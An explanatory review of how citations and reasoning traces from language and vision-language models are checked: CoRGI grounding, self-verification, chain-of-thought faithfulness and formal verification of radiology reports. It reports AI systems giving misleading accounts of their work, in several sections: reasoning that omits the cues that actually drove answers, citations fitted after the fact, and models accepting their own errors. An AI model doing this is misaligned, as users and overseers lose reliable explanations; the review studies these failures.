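Fok and Weld point out that faithfulness hardly matters when deciding whether to accept an answer, and the same is true of citations. An article that places Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka is good evidence whether or not the model used it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of support corroborative and notes that it doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had written it.

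A citation added after the answer is enough if the reader can open the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues argue that this is often difficult in law and medicine, where the documents are complex. Someone who can't tell whether a court ruling supports a claim may trust the claim because the citation suggests that the model worked from the ruling. That trust is unfounded if the model answered from memory and then added a citation to fit.

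A reader who skims a cited page may also miss a bad citation, because they are likely to look for the same words that led the model to choose it. In the Heath Ledger example, a reader who opened the cartoon summary would find the claim's wording and might stop there, even though the original summary never mentioned the actor.

A citation step that looks only for supporting sources can also give a one-sided picture. If one page supports a claim and ten contradict it, the system may correctly cite the one page and leave the reader unaware of the ten.

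Faithfulness matters more to people who will use a system repeatedly. Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relied on it should change its statement or use other evidence. Suppose the fort's website publishes new opening hours. A system that used the site would give the new hours, but one that answered from memory might keep giving the old ones with a link to the updated page. Travellers would notice the mismatch if they opened the link, but otherwise they might arrive when the fort is closed.

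Knowing where an answer came from can also help predict errors. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* reports that errors rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory instead of a relevant passage.

### Reading sources from the model's attention

*MULTATTNATTRIB* introduces a method for finding sources in long documents with text and images by reading a model's attention. When a model processes a token, each attention head assigns weights to earlier parts of the input, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each part. The method uses Qwen3-VL-30B and must first find which of its 1,536 heads respond to evidence.

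It does this with 90 examples for which the right source is known. The model processes each example twice, once unchanged and once with the source replaced by material from another document. The program selects the heads whose attention to that part of the document drops the most after the replacement. It also uses the examples to set separate thresholds for citing text and images.

To find the source of an answer, the model processes the document, the question and the finished answer in a single pass. The program averages the selected heads' attention to each image and passage, and cites any that exceed the thresholds. If none do, it cites the highest-scoring one.

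The table compares this method with prompting a model to name the sources. The scores are F1 against the known sources on 608 test items. In the last two rows, a search first narrows the document down to five passages and five images. The GPT-5.4 row gives that model's best result for each type of evidence.

| Method | Text | Image | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
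| Qwen3-VL-30B, attention | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.596 | 0.732 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, attention after search | 0.665 | 0.786 | 0.601 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted after search | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.663 |

Using attention produced better citations than prompting the same model, and took about 2 seconds per item instead of 16. *MULTATTNATTRIB* describes the results as matching GPT-5.4, which is fair for images, but GPT-5.4 with search was far ahead on text.

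These scores measure correctness, not whether the citations are faithful. The benchmark supplied the answers, so the attention shows where Qwen3-VL-30B found evidence for an answer it had been given. If the same model had written the answer from the same prompt, processing it again would closely repeat the original computation, and the attention would record how the model produced the answer. Even then, high attention to a passage wouldn't prove that the passage had influenced the wording. The procedure for selecting heads tests only whether the evidence changes the attention, so it can't show that the attention affected the answer.

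*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a more direct test, which removes the sources that a method ranks highest and measures how much less likely the model's response becomes. Doing this for every part of a long document would be slow. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) instead trains a program to predict the effect of removing a region of an image from the model's attention weights. The model already computes these weights, so reading them adds almost no time. However, the program needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually provide.

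## Checking each reasoning step against the image: CoRGI

Most users can't inspect a model's attention, but they can read the reasoning it writes before its answer. *CoRGI* (Chain of Reasoning with Grounded Insights; Yi and Shang, 2026) checks this chain of thought against the image one step at a time. It works with existing VLMs and needs no access to their internals.

### From a finished chain to a new answer

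Suppose the traveller photographs Ahsan Manzil, a pink palace with a dome, and asks what it is. The VLM generates this reasoning: "The building has a large dome. Its walls are pink. Lalbagh Fort contains a domed building, so this is probably Lalbagh Fort."

A small classifier first selects the steps that need checking against the picture. It would probably select the steps about the dome and the walls but skip the one about Lalbagh Fort, which depends on general knowledge. For each selected step, Grounding DINO, the same detector as in Woodpecker, finds the region that best fits the text. A VLM then describes what is in that region, given the step. If the detector finds no region, the VLM describes the whole picture, so, unlike in Woodpecker, a missed object doesn't automatically count as absent. Finally, a VLM writes the answer from the question, the original chain and the descriptions.

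The resulting trace makes steps about the picture easier to verify, because a reader can compare each one with a region and a description. But CoRGI doesn't label steps as right or wrong. The final VLM receives the whole chain unaltered and has to detect any conflict itself, although Yi and Shang write that CoRGI filters or corrects unsupported claims. The trace doesn't record which steps the final VLM accepted. Each description comes with an "importance" percentage based on the classifier's estimate that the step needs checking, which a reader could easily mistake for the probability that the step is true.

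Yi and Shang first trained their own network on 200,000 examples to write the descriptions. It often just reworded the reasoning step, which someone reading the trace could mistake for confirmation, or described a plausible scene that wasn't in the picture. They replaced it with a ready-made VLM.

CoRGI's design responds to what Yi and Shang call single-look bias. They argue that a VLM encodes the picture once, then reasons from that fixed representation and its language habits without consulting the image again. This overstates the architecture's limits, because the language model can draw on the encoded patches at every token, but there is good evidence that models use them poorly. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one picture, then swapped it for a similar one with a different answer. They added a line such as "Wait, let me check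 the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 34.1% of questions about the new picture correctly, compared with 88.8% when it had seen only that picture. When a separate user message asked it to look again, accuracy recovered to 85.4%. This supports CoRGI's use of separate requests to look at the picture.

### How much the check adds

Yi and Shang tested three VLMs on five benchmarks. VCR contains questions about everyday situations in film scenes, and the model has to choose an answer and a reason for it. ScienceQA and MMMU contain school and college questions, MathVista contains mathematics problems with pictures, and HallusionBench contains images and questions designed to provoke hallucinations. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the bare model, with chain of thought, and with CoRGI.

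| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR, answer | 63.0 → 61.3 → 63.3 | 45.1 → 50.7 → 52.5 | 55.9 → 52.7 → 56.0 |
| VCR, reason | 60.9 → 59.9 → 61.6 | 37.1 → 50.7 → 53.0 | 52.2 → 52.3 → 56.5 |
| VCR, both | 32.6 → 39.2 → 41.0 | 11.6 → 19.3 → 21.0 | 26.4 → 34.2 → 34.7 |
| ScienceQA | 81.2 → 82.7 → 82.8 | 58.2 → 63.4 → 63.9 | 75.1 → 74.6 → 77.5 |
| MMMU | 46.6 → 47.3 → 48.7 | 32.2 → 32.3 → 34.3 | 44.5 → 45.0 → 45.8 |
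| MathVista | 61.3 → 60.2 → 62.2 | 26.5 → 27.1 → 29.3 | 34.9 → 36.0 → 39.8 |
| HallusionBench | 60.3 → 57.2 → 61.2 | 44.6 → 45.0 → 48.2 | 58.0 → 58.4 → 59.3 |

The paper highlights CoRGI's gains over the bare model, which include the effect of writing out the reasoning (chain of thought). On VCR questions that require both the answer and the reason, CoRGI raised Qwen's score by 8.4 points. Chain of thought alone raised it by 6.6, so the check added 1.8. For Gemma, the check added only 0.5 of the 8.3-point gain. Averaged over all 21 comparisons in the table, CoRGI scored 4.0 points higher than the bare model and 2.1 points higher than chain of thought.

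Comparing CoRGI only with chain of thought can also overstate its benefit, because chain of thought lowered accuracy relative to direct answers in six of the 21 cases. On HallusionBench, Qwen scored 60.3% when answering directly, 57.2% with chain of thought, and 61.2% with CoRGI. CoRGI therefore gained 4.0 points over chain of thought but only 0.9 over direct answers.

CoRGI did best in every comparison, so the benefit is probably real, if small. It also takes many more model calls, and it wasn't compared with other ways of using them, such as having the model answer several times and taking the most common answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Aha Moment Revisited* that this raised VLAA-Thinker-7B's score on geometry questions from 48.3% to 52.1% without any check.

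To find out which parts of the check matter, Yi and Shang removed them one at a time from the Qwen version.

| Version | VCR, answer | VCR, reason | VCR, both | ScienceQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoRGI | 63.3 | 61.6 | 41.0 | 82.8 | 48.7 |
| Every step checked | 61.4 | 59.2 | 40.9 | 82.4 | 47.9 |
| Whole picture instead of regions | 62.0 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 82.7 | 48.4 |
| Descriptions written without seeing the step | 61.1 | 61.4 | 40.4 | 82.2 | 47.9 |
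| No check (chain of thought only) | 61.3 | 59.9 | 39.2 | 82.7 | 47.3 |

When CoRGI used the whole image instead of regions, it kept 1.6 points of its 1.8-point gain on VCR questions that require both the answer and the reason, and 1.1 points of its 1.4-point gain on MMMU. On these tests, most of the benefit seems to come from having a VLM describe the image again rather than from finding the right region. The regions mattered more when the model chose only the answer or only the reason.

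With one part of CoRGI removed, five of the 15 scores are below the score with no check, so poorly chosen evidence can do harm. Hiding the reasoning step from the VLM that writes the descriptions also lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.2 points. The step indicates what that VLM should look for, but also what it is expected to find.

### When the chain starts in the wrong direction

Yi and Shang acknowledge that CoRGI doesn't revise the chain itself, so an early mistake can carry through every later step before the check begins. They add that if the reasoning goes wrong because the model lacks knowledge, accurate descriptions of the image may not be enough to recover the right answer.

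In the Ahsan Manzil example, the descriptions would confirm the dome and the pink walls, but the mistake is in the step the classifier skipped. The final VLM would then read a chain that ends in "Lalbagh Fort" and accurate evidence that doesn't contradict it, so it may well keep the name. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the 18 VLMs it studied tended to reinforce an early answer as they reasoned instead of revising it.

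Uppaal and colleagues correct the chain as well as checking it. When their checker finds a step that misdescribes the picture, the model rewrites that step, with up to three attempts, and continues reasoning from the new version. They tested this with ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a benchmark of fine visual details:

| Checker | Steps that misdescribe the picture (%) | Correct answers (%) |
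|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

The two larger checkers removed almost the same share of bad steps, but accuracy rose with one and fell with the other, so more accurate descriptions in the reasoning evidently don't guarantee a better answer. ThinkLite-VL missed most of its own errors. The figures may somewhat overstate how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, since another Claude model judged which steps were wrong.

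### When one model writes and checks

Yi and Shang suggest Qwen-2.5VL-7B both to write the reasoning chain and to describe the image regions. If it mistakes a water tank for a dome while reasoning, it may make the same mistake when it looks at the region. A close-up helps if the tank was too small to make out, but not if the model confuses tanks with domes at any size. Qwen scored higher than LLaVA and Gemma on every benchmark, so if it also checked their chains, some of their gains may have come from having a stronger model look at the picture.

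Another model is a better checker only if it makes different mistakes, and models with a common origin often make the same ones. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. Their right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 on average within families and 0.53 between them. Some correlation is unavoidable because certain questions are hard for every model, and the Qwen2.5-VL group included three fine-tuned versions of similar 7-billion-parameter models. Even so, Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

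*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing which questions different models answer without much regard to the picture. The correlation was 0.51 between models from the same family and 0.37 between models from different families, although there were only four same-family pairs. Choosing a strong checker from another company may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, for text models, errors also overlap more among models that are more accurate.

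In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs are more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. Six open models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which of the six had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

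Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because in 79% of cases it repeated the error or gave a compatible one. Medical images are a hard test for small models. Jin and colleagues found that five of the VLMs accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general benchmarks than on medical images.

Their method, MirageCheck, uses the same model but controls what it is shown. The model first solves the problem again without its original answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question, such as which lung contains a shadow. In a fresh session, it answers that question from the image without either answer, and a last step decides which answer the observation supports. In CoRGI, by contrast, the VLM that examines the region has already been given the claim.

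MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative. But the published averages imply that it also rejected about 38% of right answers, compared with about 16% when a model was simply asked to check the answer. When Jin and colleagues had the models revise their answers over five rounds, simple self-checking lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while MirageCheck kept it almost unchanged at 41.3%.

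Self-checking did better in *When to Rethink*, which uses mostly non-medical questions. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 60.5% to 63.6%. But the result depended heavily on the prompt. Across five wordings of the request to check, the 3-billion-parameter version scored between 47.2% and 52.4% on one benchmark, and no wording was best on every benchmark. Having the model write its own checking questions worked less well, and accuracy fell as it wrote more of them. With two or three questions, it did worse on tables than with no check. The paper suggests that the questions carry over the model's own uncertainty.

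In the same paper, stronger outside judges gave larger gains. The models' own decisions to accept or rethink an answer were right about 69% to 72% of the time on average. On ScienceQA, 86.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's decisions were right, but accepting every first answer would have been right 84.6% of the time. The paper's own system, MOTIVE, averages five checking prompts and trains the model on labelled answers, which raised the share of right decisions to between 77% and 80%.

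Self-checking may also be weak because the model barely uses the image. Wu and colleagues had six VLMs choose the best of their own answers to geometry questions, with and without the image. The image improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for four of them. The other two did better without it, including VLAA-Thinker-3B, which scored 31.6% without the image and 27.5% with it. Always taking that model's most probable answer would have scored 44.2%.

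### What a passing step reveals about the model

A step can pass an independent check without having contributed to the answer, just as a correct citation can name a source that the model didn't use. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs about the colours of polygons and, in some versions of the picture, added marks that indicated one of the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 50 of 100 scenes right without marks and 91 right when the marks indicated the correct colour. Many of the extra right answers must have depended on the marks. If the model had written "The octagon is purple", CoRGI could have found the octagon and confirmed its colour, but the trace would not have shown that the model had relied on the marks.

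Marks that indicated a wrong colour were just as effective. On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without marks, it chose the indicated wrong colour 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning didn't mention the marks. A check of the octagon might catch the false colour, unless the same marks also misled the checker. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model mentioned at least one of the cues more often, but it still chose that answer in 49 scenes. Its explanations mentioned a cue in 43 of those scenes, but 35 mentioned only the written hint, so a reader could have thought that the hint alone caused the error.

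*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* removes objects from more ordinary photographs and measures the correlation between an object's effect on the answer and its mention in the reasoning. For reasoning written before the answer, which is the kind CoRGI checks, the average correlation was only 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written afterwards, it was 0.30 and 0.26.

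Some of that difference may be noise. In a control with one model, the researchers ran photographs through the editing program without removing anything. When the model reasoned before answering, this alone shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When it answered first, the average shift was 0.035 with nothing removed and 0.096 with an object removed. Shifts unrelated to the object would weaken the correlation even if the reasoning were faithful.

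In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the image regions a model examines affect its answer. They studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of a picture as they reason. When they replaced the zoomed-in region with a different part of the picture, accuracy hardly changed, and in some cases it rose slightly. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning had a much larger effect. The models still had the full picture, so they may have found the relevant detail there. But a reader who sees the correct region in the trace can't assume that the answer depended on it.

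Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in but not for choosing a useful region. CoRGI doesn't train its VLMs this way, so the result may not apply to it. A similar test of CoRGI would replace the description of the dome with a false one and see whether the final answer changes. The ablation removes parts of the check but doesn't include this test, so it shows that the evidence raises average accuracy but not which answers depend on it.

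## Checking X-ray reports with a logic solver

CoRGI checks the steps of a model's reasoning against the picture. Another kind of check ignores the picture and tests whether the conclusion follows from the steps. Radiology reports suit this approach because they usually put observations and conclusions in separate sections. The Findings section describes what is visible in the X-ray, and the Impression section gives the diagnoses. A VLM drafting a report may describe a sign of a disease but omit the diagnosis, or diagnose a disease that nothing in its findings suggests.

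*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for these drafts. A language model turns the findings into true or false values, a set of rules links findings to diagnoses, and the logic solver Z3 tests each diagnosis. The usual scores compare the draft with a radiologist's report, which the verifier doesn't need. Because those scores measure overlap in wording, they penalise a correct paraphrase. None of the seven VLMs in the study got above 0.021 for a full report on one such score, BLEU (which runs from 0 to 1).

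### Proof by failing to find a counterexample

A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. "It is raining and it is not cold" is satisfiable, because rain could be true and cold false. "It is raining and it is not raining" is unsatisfiable, because no choice works. For formulas this simple, a solver such as Z3 either finds a choice that works or proves that none exists.

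A program can use the same search to prove that premises entail a conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and uses the solver to check whether all of these statements can be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows, and if they can, the values the solver found are a counterexample.

For a diagnosis $d$, the verifier gives the solver this formula:

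$$\Phi \wedge K \wedge \neg d$$

Here $\Phi$ is the list of findings with their values, $K$ is the set of rules, and $\neg d$ means "not this diagnosis". The solver takes milliseconds.

GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians then checked and revised them. Each rule either gives a condition that is enough for a diagnosis or makes two diagnoses mutually exclusive. A smaller language model, GPT-OSS-20B, translates the Findings section into logical formulas, a step known as autoformalization. It gives a finding the value 1 if the report explicitly affirms it, and 0 if the report denies it, doesn't mention it or is unclear about it. A string-matching program picks out the diagnoses in the Impression section.

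### One finding, one diagnosis and four verdicts

The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner at the bottom edge of each lung, where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Fluid around the lung, called a pleural effusion, can collect there and make the corner look blunt. Let $b$ stand for "a costophrenic angle is blunted" and $e$ for "there is a pleural effusion", and suppose that the only rule is $b \Rightarrow e$. There are four possible combinations:

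| $b$ | $e$ | Rule $b \Rightarrow e$ |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | holds |
| true | false | broken |
| false | true | holds |
| false | false | holds |

The verifier sets $b$ according to the report, sets $e$ to false and asks whether the rule can still hold. With the diagnosis either present in the Impression or absent from it, this gives four verdicts:

| Findings | Impression | Can the rule hold with $e$ false? | Verdict |
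|---|---|---|---|
| "The left costophrenic angle is blunted." | "Pleural effusion." | No | Supported |
| "The costophrenic angles are sharp." | "Pleural effusion." | Yes | Unsupported |
| "The left costophrenic angle is blunted." | "No acute disease." | No | Missed |
| "The costophrenic angles are sharp." | "No acute disease." | Yes | Correctly excluded |

Singh and colleagues also call an unsupported diagnosis "hallucinated", which is too strong. The rule still holds when $b$ is false and $e$ is true, so sharp angles leave an effusion unproven but don't rule it out.

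Contradictory findings would make every diagnosis count as supported. If the findings imply two diagnoses that exclude each other, no choice of values satisfies both the findings and the rules, so the solver finds no counterexample to any diagnosis. A verifier can prevent this by checking that the findings and rules can all be true together before it tests a diagnosis.

A person can see how each verdict follows from the listed findings and the rule, and can then look for the blunted angle in the X-ray, which makes the diagnosis easier to verify. As with the earlier checks, the trace doesn't show how the VLM arrived at the diagnosis.

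### Seven models on five datasets

Singh and colleagues define two scores that need no outside labels. Soundness is the share of the diagnoses in the Impression that the findings entail. Completeness is the share of the entailed diagnoses that the Impression includes. In terms of the verdicts:

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\text{supported}}{\text{supported} + \text{unsupported}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{supported}}{\text{supported} + \text{missed}}$$

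They tested three general VLMs and four medical ones on five collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, Indiana-IU, CheXpert-Plus, CheXpert and NIH-CXR. These are the published averages, with the solver's verdicts as the standard for every column:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 0.534 | 0.359 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.618 | 0.429 | 0.964 | 0.922 |
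| Llava-Mistral-7B | 0.532 | 0.241 | 0.970 | 0.893 |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 0.475 | 0.200 | 0.956 | 0.839 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.676 | 0.543 | 0.965 | 0.939 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.785 | 0.711 | 0.981 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.944 | 0.428 | 0.994 | 0.874 |

Qwen3-VL-8B appears to meet the soundness target of at least 0.99 that Singh and colleagues set for clinical use, but the last two columns can't come from the formulas. Precision is the share of stated diagnoses that the standard confirms, so when the solver is the standard, precision and soundness are the same quantity, as are recall and completeness. Each pair of columns should match, but the values are far apart.

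The published figures fit a different calculation, which counts every pairing of an image with a possible diagnosis:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{unsupported}}{\text{all pairs}} \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Given Lingshu-7B's soundness, 4.38% of all pairs would then be unsupported diagnoses. Its precision and recall imply that another 5.02% were supported diagnoses and 8.97% were missed ones. These shares give a completeness of 0.9103 and a specificity (the share of non-entailed diagnoses that the model left out) of 0.9491, both of which match the published values to four decimal places.

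In most pairs, the findings don't entail the diagnosis and the model doesn't state it. These easy cases raise both scores towards 1, and a model that always left the Impression blank would get a perfect soundness score. By the paper's own formulas, soundness ranges from 0.47 to 0.94 and completeness from 0.20 to 0.71, and no model reaches the target.

The lower figures still support the differences between models that Singh and colleagues describe. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely stated a diagnosis that its findings didn't entail, but it left out more than half of the diagnoses they did entail. Llava-Vicuna-7B left out 80% of the entailed diagnoses, and most of those it stated were unsupported. MedGemma-27B was the most balanced.

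### What the filter removed

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues used the verifier as a filter that deletes every diagnosis the findings don't entail. They ran it on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, whose X-rays are labeled with diagnoses. Precision rose in all 14 comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.178, and recall fell in all of them, by 0.010 to 0.092. Recall couldn't have risen, because the filter doesn't add the diagnoses that the solver marks as missed.

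After filtering, only entailed diagnoses remain, so soundness should be exactly 1 by the paper's formula, but the published scores range from 0.93 to 0.98. This is probably because the experiment uses the same all-pairs calculation with the datasets' labels as the standard instead of the solver. If so, the change in completeness should equal the change in recall multiplied by the share of pairs with a positive label. Consistent with this, the ratio between the two changes is nearly constant within each dataset, at about 0.21 for CheXpert and 0.08 for NIH. The calculation also reproduces the precision gains. For MedGemma-27B on NIH, it gives a rise from about 0.40 to 0.58, which matches the published gain of 0.178.

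If this explanation is right, we can also tell from the published changes how many of the deleted diagnoses were correct. Soundness rises by the share of pairs in which the filter removed a false diagnosis, and completeness falls by the share in which it removed a true one.

| Model | CheXpert: precision, recall (points) | Deleted diagnoses that were right | NIH: precision, recall (points) | Deleted diagnoses that were right |
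|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | +0.2, −6.0 | 29% | +17.8, −3.3 | 9% |
| MedGemma-4B | +1.0, −6.0 | 39% | +4.3, −3.6 | 11% |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | +7.4, −3.8 | 15% | +7.1, −5.9 | 10% |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | +3.3, −4.2 | 18% | +0.2, −7.8 | 15% |
| Lingshu-7B | +0.3, −9.2 | 38% | +8.4, −5.1 | 11% |
| Lingshu-32B | +1.6, −6.4 | 30% | +10.2, −4.4 | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.3, −1.1 | 28% | +5.2, −1.0 | 6% |

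The loss of recall is large relative to the models' original recall, although Singh and colleagues call it modest. On CheXpert, MedGemma-27B's recall fell from about 14% to 8%, so the filter discarded roughly four in ten of its correct diagnoses. Precision stayed at about 30%, as expected if the same number of diagnoses were deleted at random. The filter did much better on NIH, where about nine in ten of the diagnoses it deleted were false.

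The 30% also means about 70% of the diagnoses that passed the solver disagreed with the labels. Some of these disagreements are probably labelling errors, because software extracted most of the labels in these datasets from radiologists' reports. The rest are false diagnoses that follow from the findings and the rules.

### A guarantee with conditions

The paper's abstract calls the filter a "rigorous post-hoc guarantee", but the main text explains that the guarantee is conditional. If the VLM has described the X-ray correctly, the language model has translated the description faithfully and the rules are right, then every diagnosis that passes the filter follows. Engineers often verify software and hardware under conditions like these, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. It is useful to the extent that the assumptions hold.

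Suppose the VLM mistakes a shadow for a blunted angle and writes, "The left costophrenic angle is blunted. Impression: pleural effusion." The solver marks the diagnosis as supported, although the patient has no fluid around the lung. If the VLM overlooks a blunted angle and reports no disease, the solver marks the diagnosis as "correctly excluded".

VLMs make both mistakes often. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared X-ray reports for 478 emergency patients with same-day CT scans. MedGemma reported 145 of the 202 pleural effusions, but it also reported effusions in 69 of the 276 patients who had none, so about a third of the effusions it reported were false. The solver would have passed all of these false effusions if the reports' findings had included a blunted angle. Lingshu reported only 43 of the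 202. Some of the missed effusions may have been visible on CT but too small to see on an X-ray.

The rules can also be wrong. Old scarring can blunt the costophrenic angle without any fluid, so the rule $b \Rightarrow e$ would let the solver "prove" an effusion in a patient who only has a scar. Many signs on an X-ray make a diagnosis likely rather than certain, and if a rule leaves out the exceptions, the solver treats a likely diagnosis as proven. A missing rule causes the opposite error, much as a missing fact does in the landmark graph, because the filter then deletes a correct diagnosis.

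### Findings that the report hedges or leaves out

Radiologists often write that a finding is possible or likely. For example, a report might read, "There may be slight blunting of the left costophrenic angle. Impression: small pleural effusion." This doesn't explicitly affirm the blunting, so under Singh and colleagues' closed-world assumption the blunting should get the value 0, and the filter would delete the effusion even if the patient has one.

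Singh and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that in clinical practice, readers take a significant finding to be absent if the report doesn't mention it. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, arguing that radiologists leave out parts of their reasoning to keep reports short, so it is often unclear whether an unmentioned finding is absent. For example, a report may state "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart that commonly goes with it. A verifier with a rule based on heart size would mark that diagnosis as unsupported.

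Hedging is also common. In the 1,473 chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, 2,066 findings were tentative, compared with 14,049 structured findings in total. Radiologists wrote these reports, but VLMs may hedge more or less often.

Even if the value of a hedged finding were left open, the verifier would still delete the diagnosis. The solver could return "no blunting, no effusion" as a counterexample, so the effusion would remain unproved, and the verifier treats unproved diagnoses as false. It could instead run the test twice, once with the hedged finding true and once with it false. If the diagnosis follows only when the finding is true, the verifier could report that the diagnosis depends on the possible blunting and leave the decision to the radiologist.

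When the solver treats unmentioned findings as absent, it can also prove a diagnosis without enough evidence. For example, a rule might require a cloudy area in the lung and no loss of lung volume. A report that never mentions volume would automatically meet the second condition, so the solver could prove a diagnosis partly from something nobody had checked.

Researchers who extract labels from radiology reports treat uncertain and unmentioned findings in different ways. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) counts unmentioned findings in chest CT reports as absent, as Singh and colleagues do, but counts possible or suspected findings as present. Under that convention, the phrase "may be slight blunting" would be enough to prove an effusion. *GreenRFM* (2026) uses a third value for findings that are ambiguous, uncertain or missing from the report.

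Rabaey and colleagues replace the categories with probabilities. They had four language models compare sentences containing 42 common hedging phrases, used the comparisons to rank the phrases from "less likely" (lowest) to "most likely" (highest), and converted the ranks into probabilities. Six doctors each judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average. A solver that works only with true and false can't use these probabilities directly, but a verifier could use them to decide which findings to test both as true and as false.

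### Errors in translation

Experts in formal verification checked 100 of the verifier's translations and found no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in 100 random translations is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03. At 95% confidence, the error rate could therefore be as high as 3%. The experts' check also doesn't settle the problem of hedging, because recording "may be slight blunting" as absent is correct under the paper's convention.

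Many reports can contain an error even when the error rate for each finding is low. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract labels from reports on X-rays of the arm and hand. GPT-4o got 98.1% to 99.0% of individual labels right, but every label was right in only 74% to 86% of reports. It also identified only some of the findings that people had marked as uncertain.

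Translation is harder when the model has to write the logical formula itself. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested three small language models on English sentences with known translations. The models' formulas matched the reference 66% to 74% of the time on three standard collections, but only 23% of the time on a new set of longer sentences. In the X-ray verifier, GPT-OSS-20B only chooses values for a fixed list of findings, so its error rate is probably much lower.

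A wrong formula can be hard to notice because it may give the expected result. A separate paper, *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a translation that reverses a "greater than" sign. The solver returns the same verdict as for the correct formula, although the two have different meanings. Of 950 real translations in the paper's benchmark, 260 had this kind of fault, though some may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous problem, since each translation was compared with a single reference. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to spot such faults. Given one faithful and one faulty translation, the model scores the faithful one higher 96% of the time. It can give useful warnings, but relying on it brings back the kind of fallible judgment that the solver was supposed to replace.

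*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a text model's free-form chain of thought into logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether it follows from the earlier steps. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense. For example, the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth in 2005 until the system adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The system displays the added premises in ordinary language, so readers can see what they would have to accept for the reasoning to hold.

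Only 45% of the chains passed on a set of logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law. On the puzzles, 6% of the chains that passed had wrong answers, compared with 24% without the check. The error rate fell from 19% to 16% on the biomedical questions and from 20% to 13% on tax law. Passing was therefore strong evidence of a right answer on the puzzles but added little on the biomedical questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove that the translated reasoning follows from the premises, but not that the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

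Some verifiers avoid counting their own failures against the model. VeriCoT labels a step "untranslatable" if it can't express the step in logic, separating it from contradictions. *Prove What You Can* (2026) leaves out any step it can't translate or prove and never treats it as evidence against the model.

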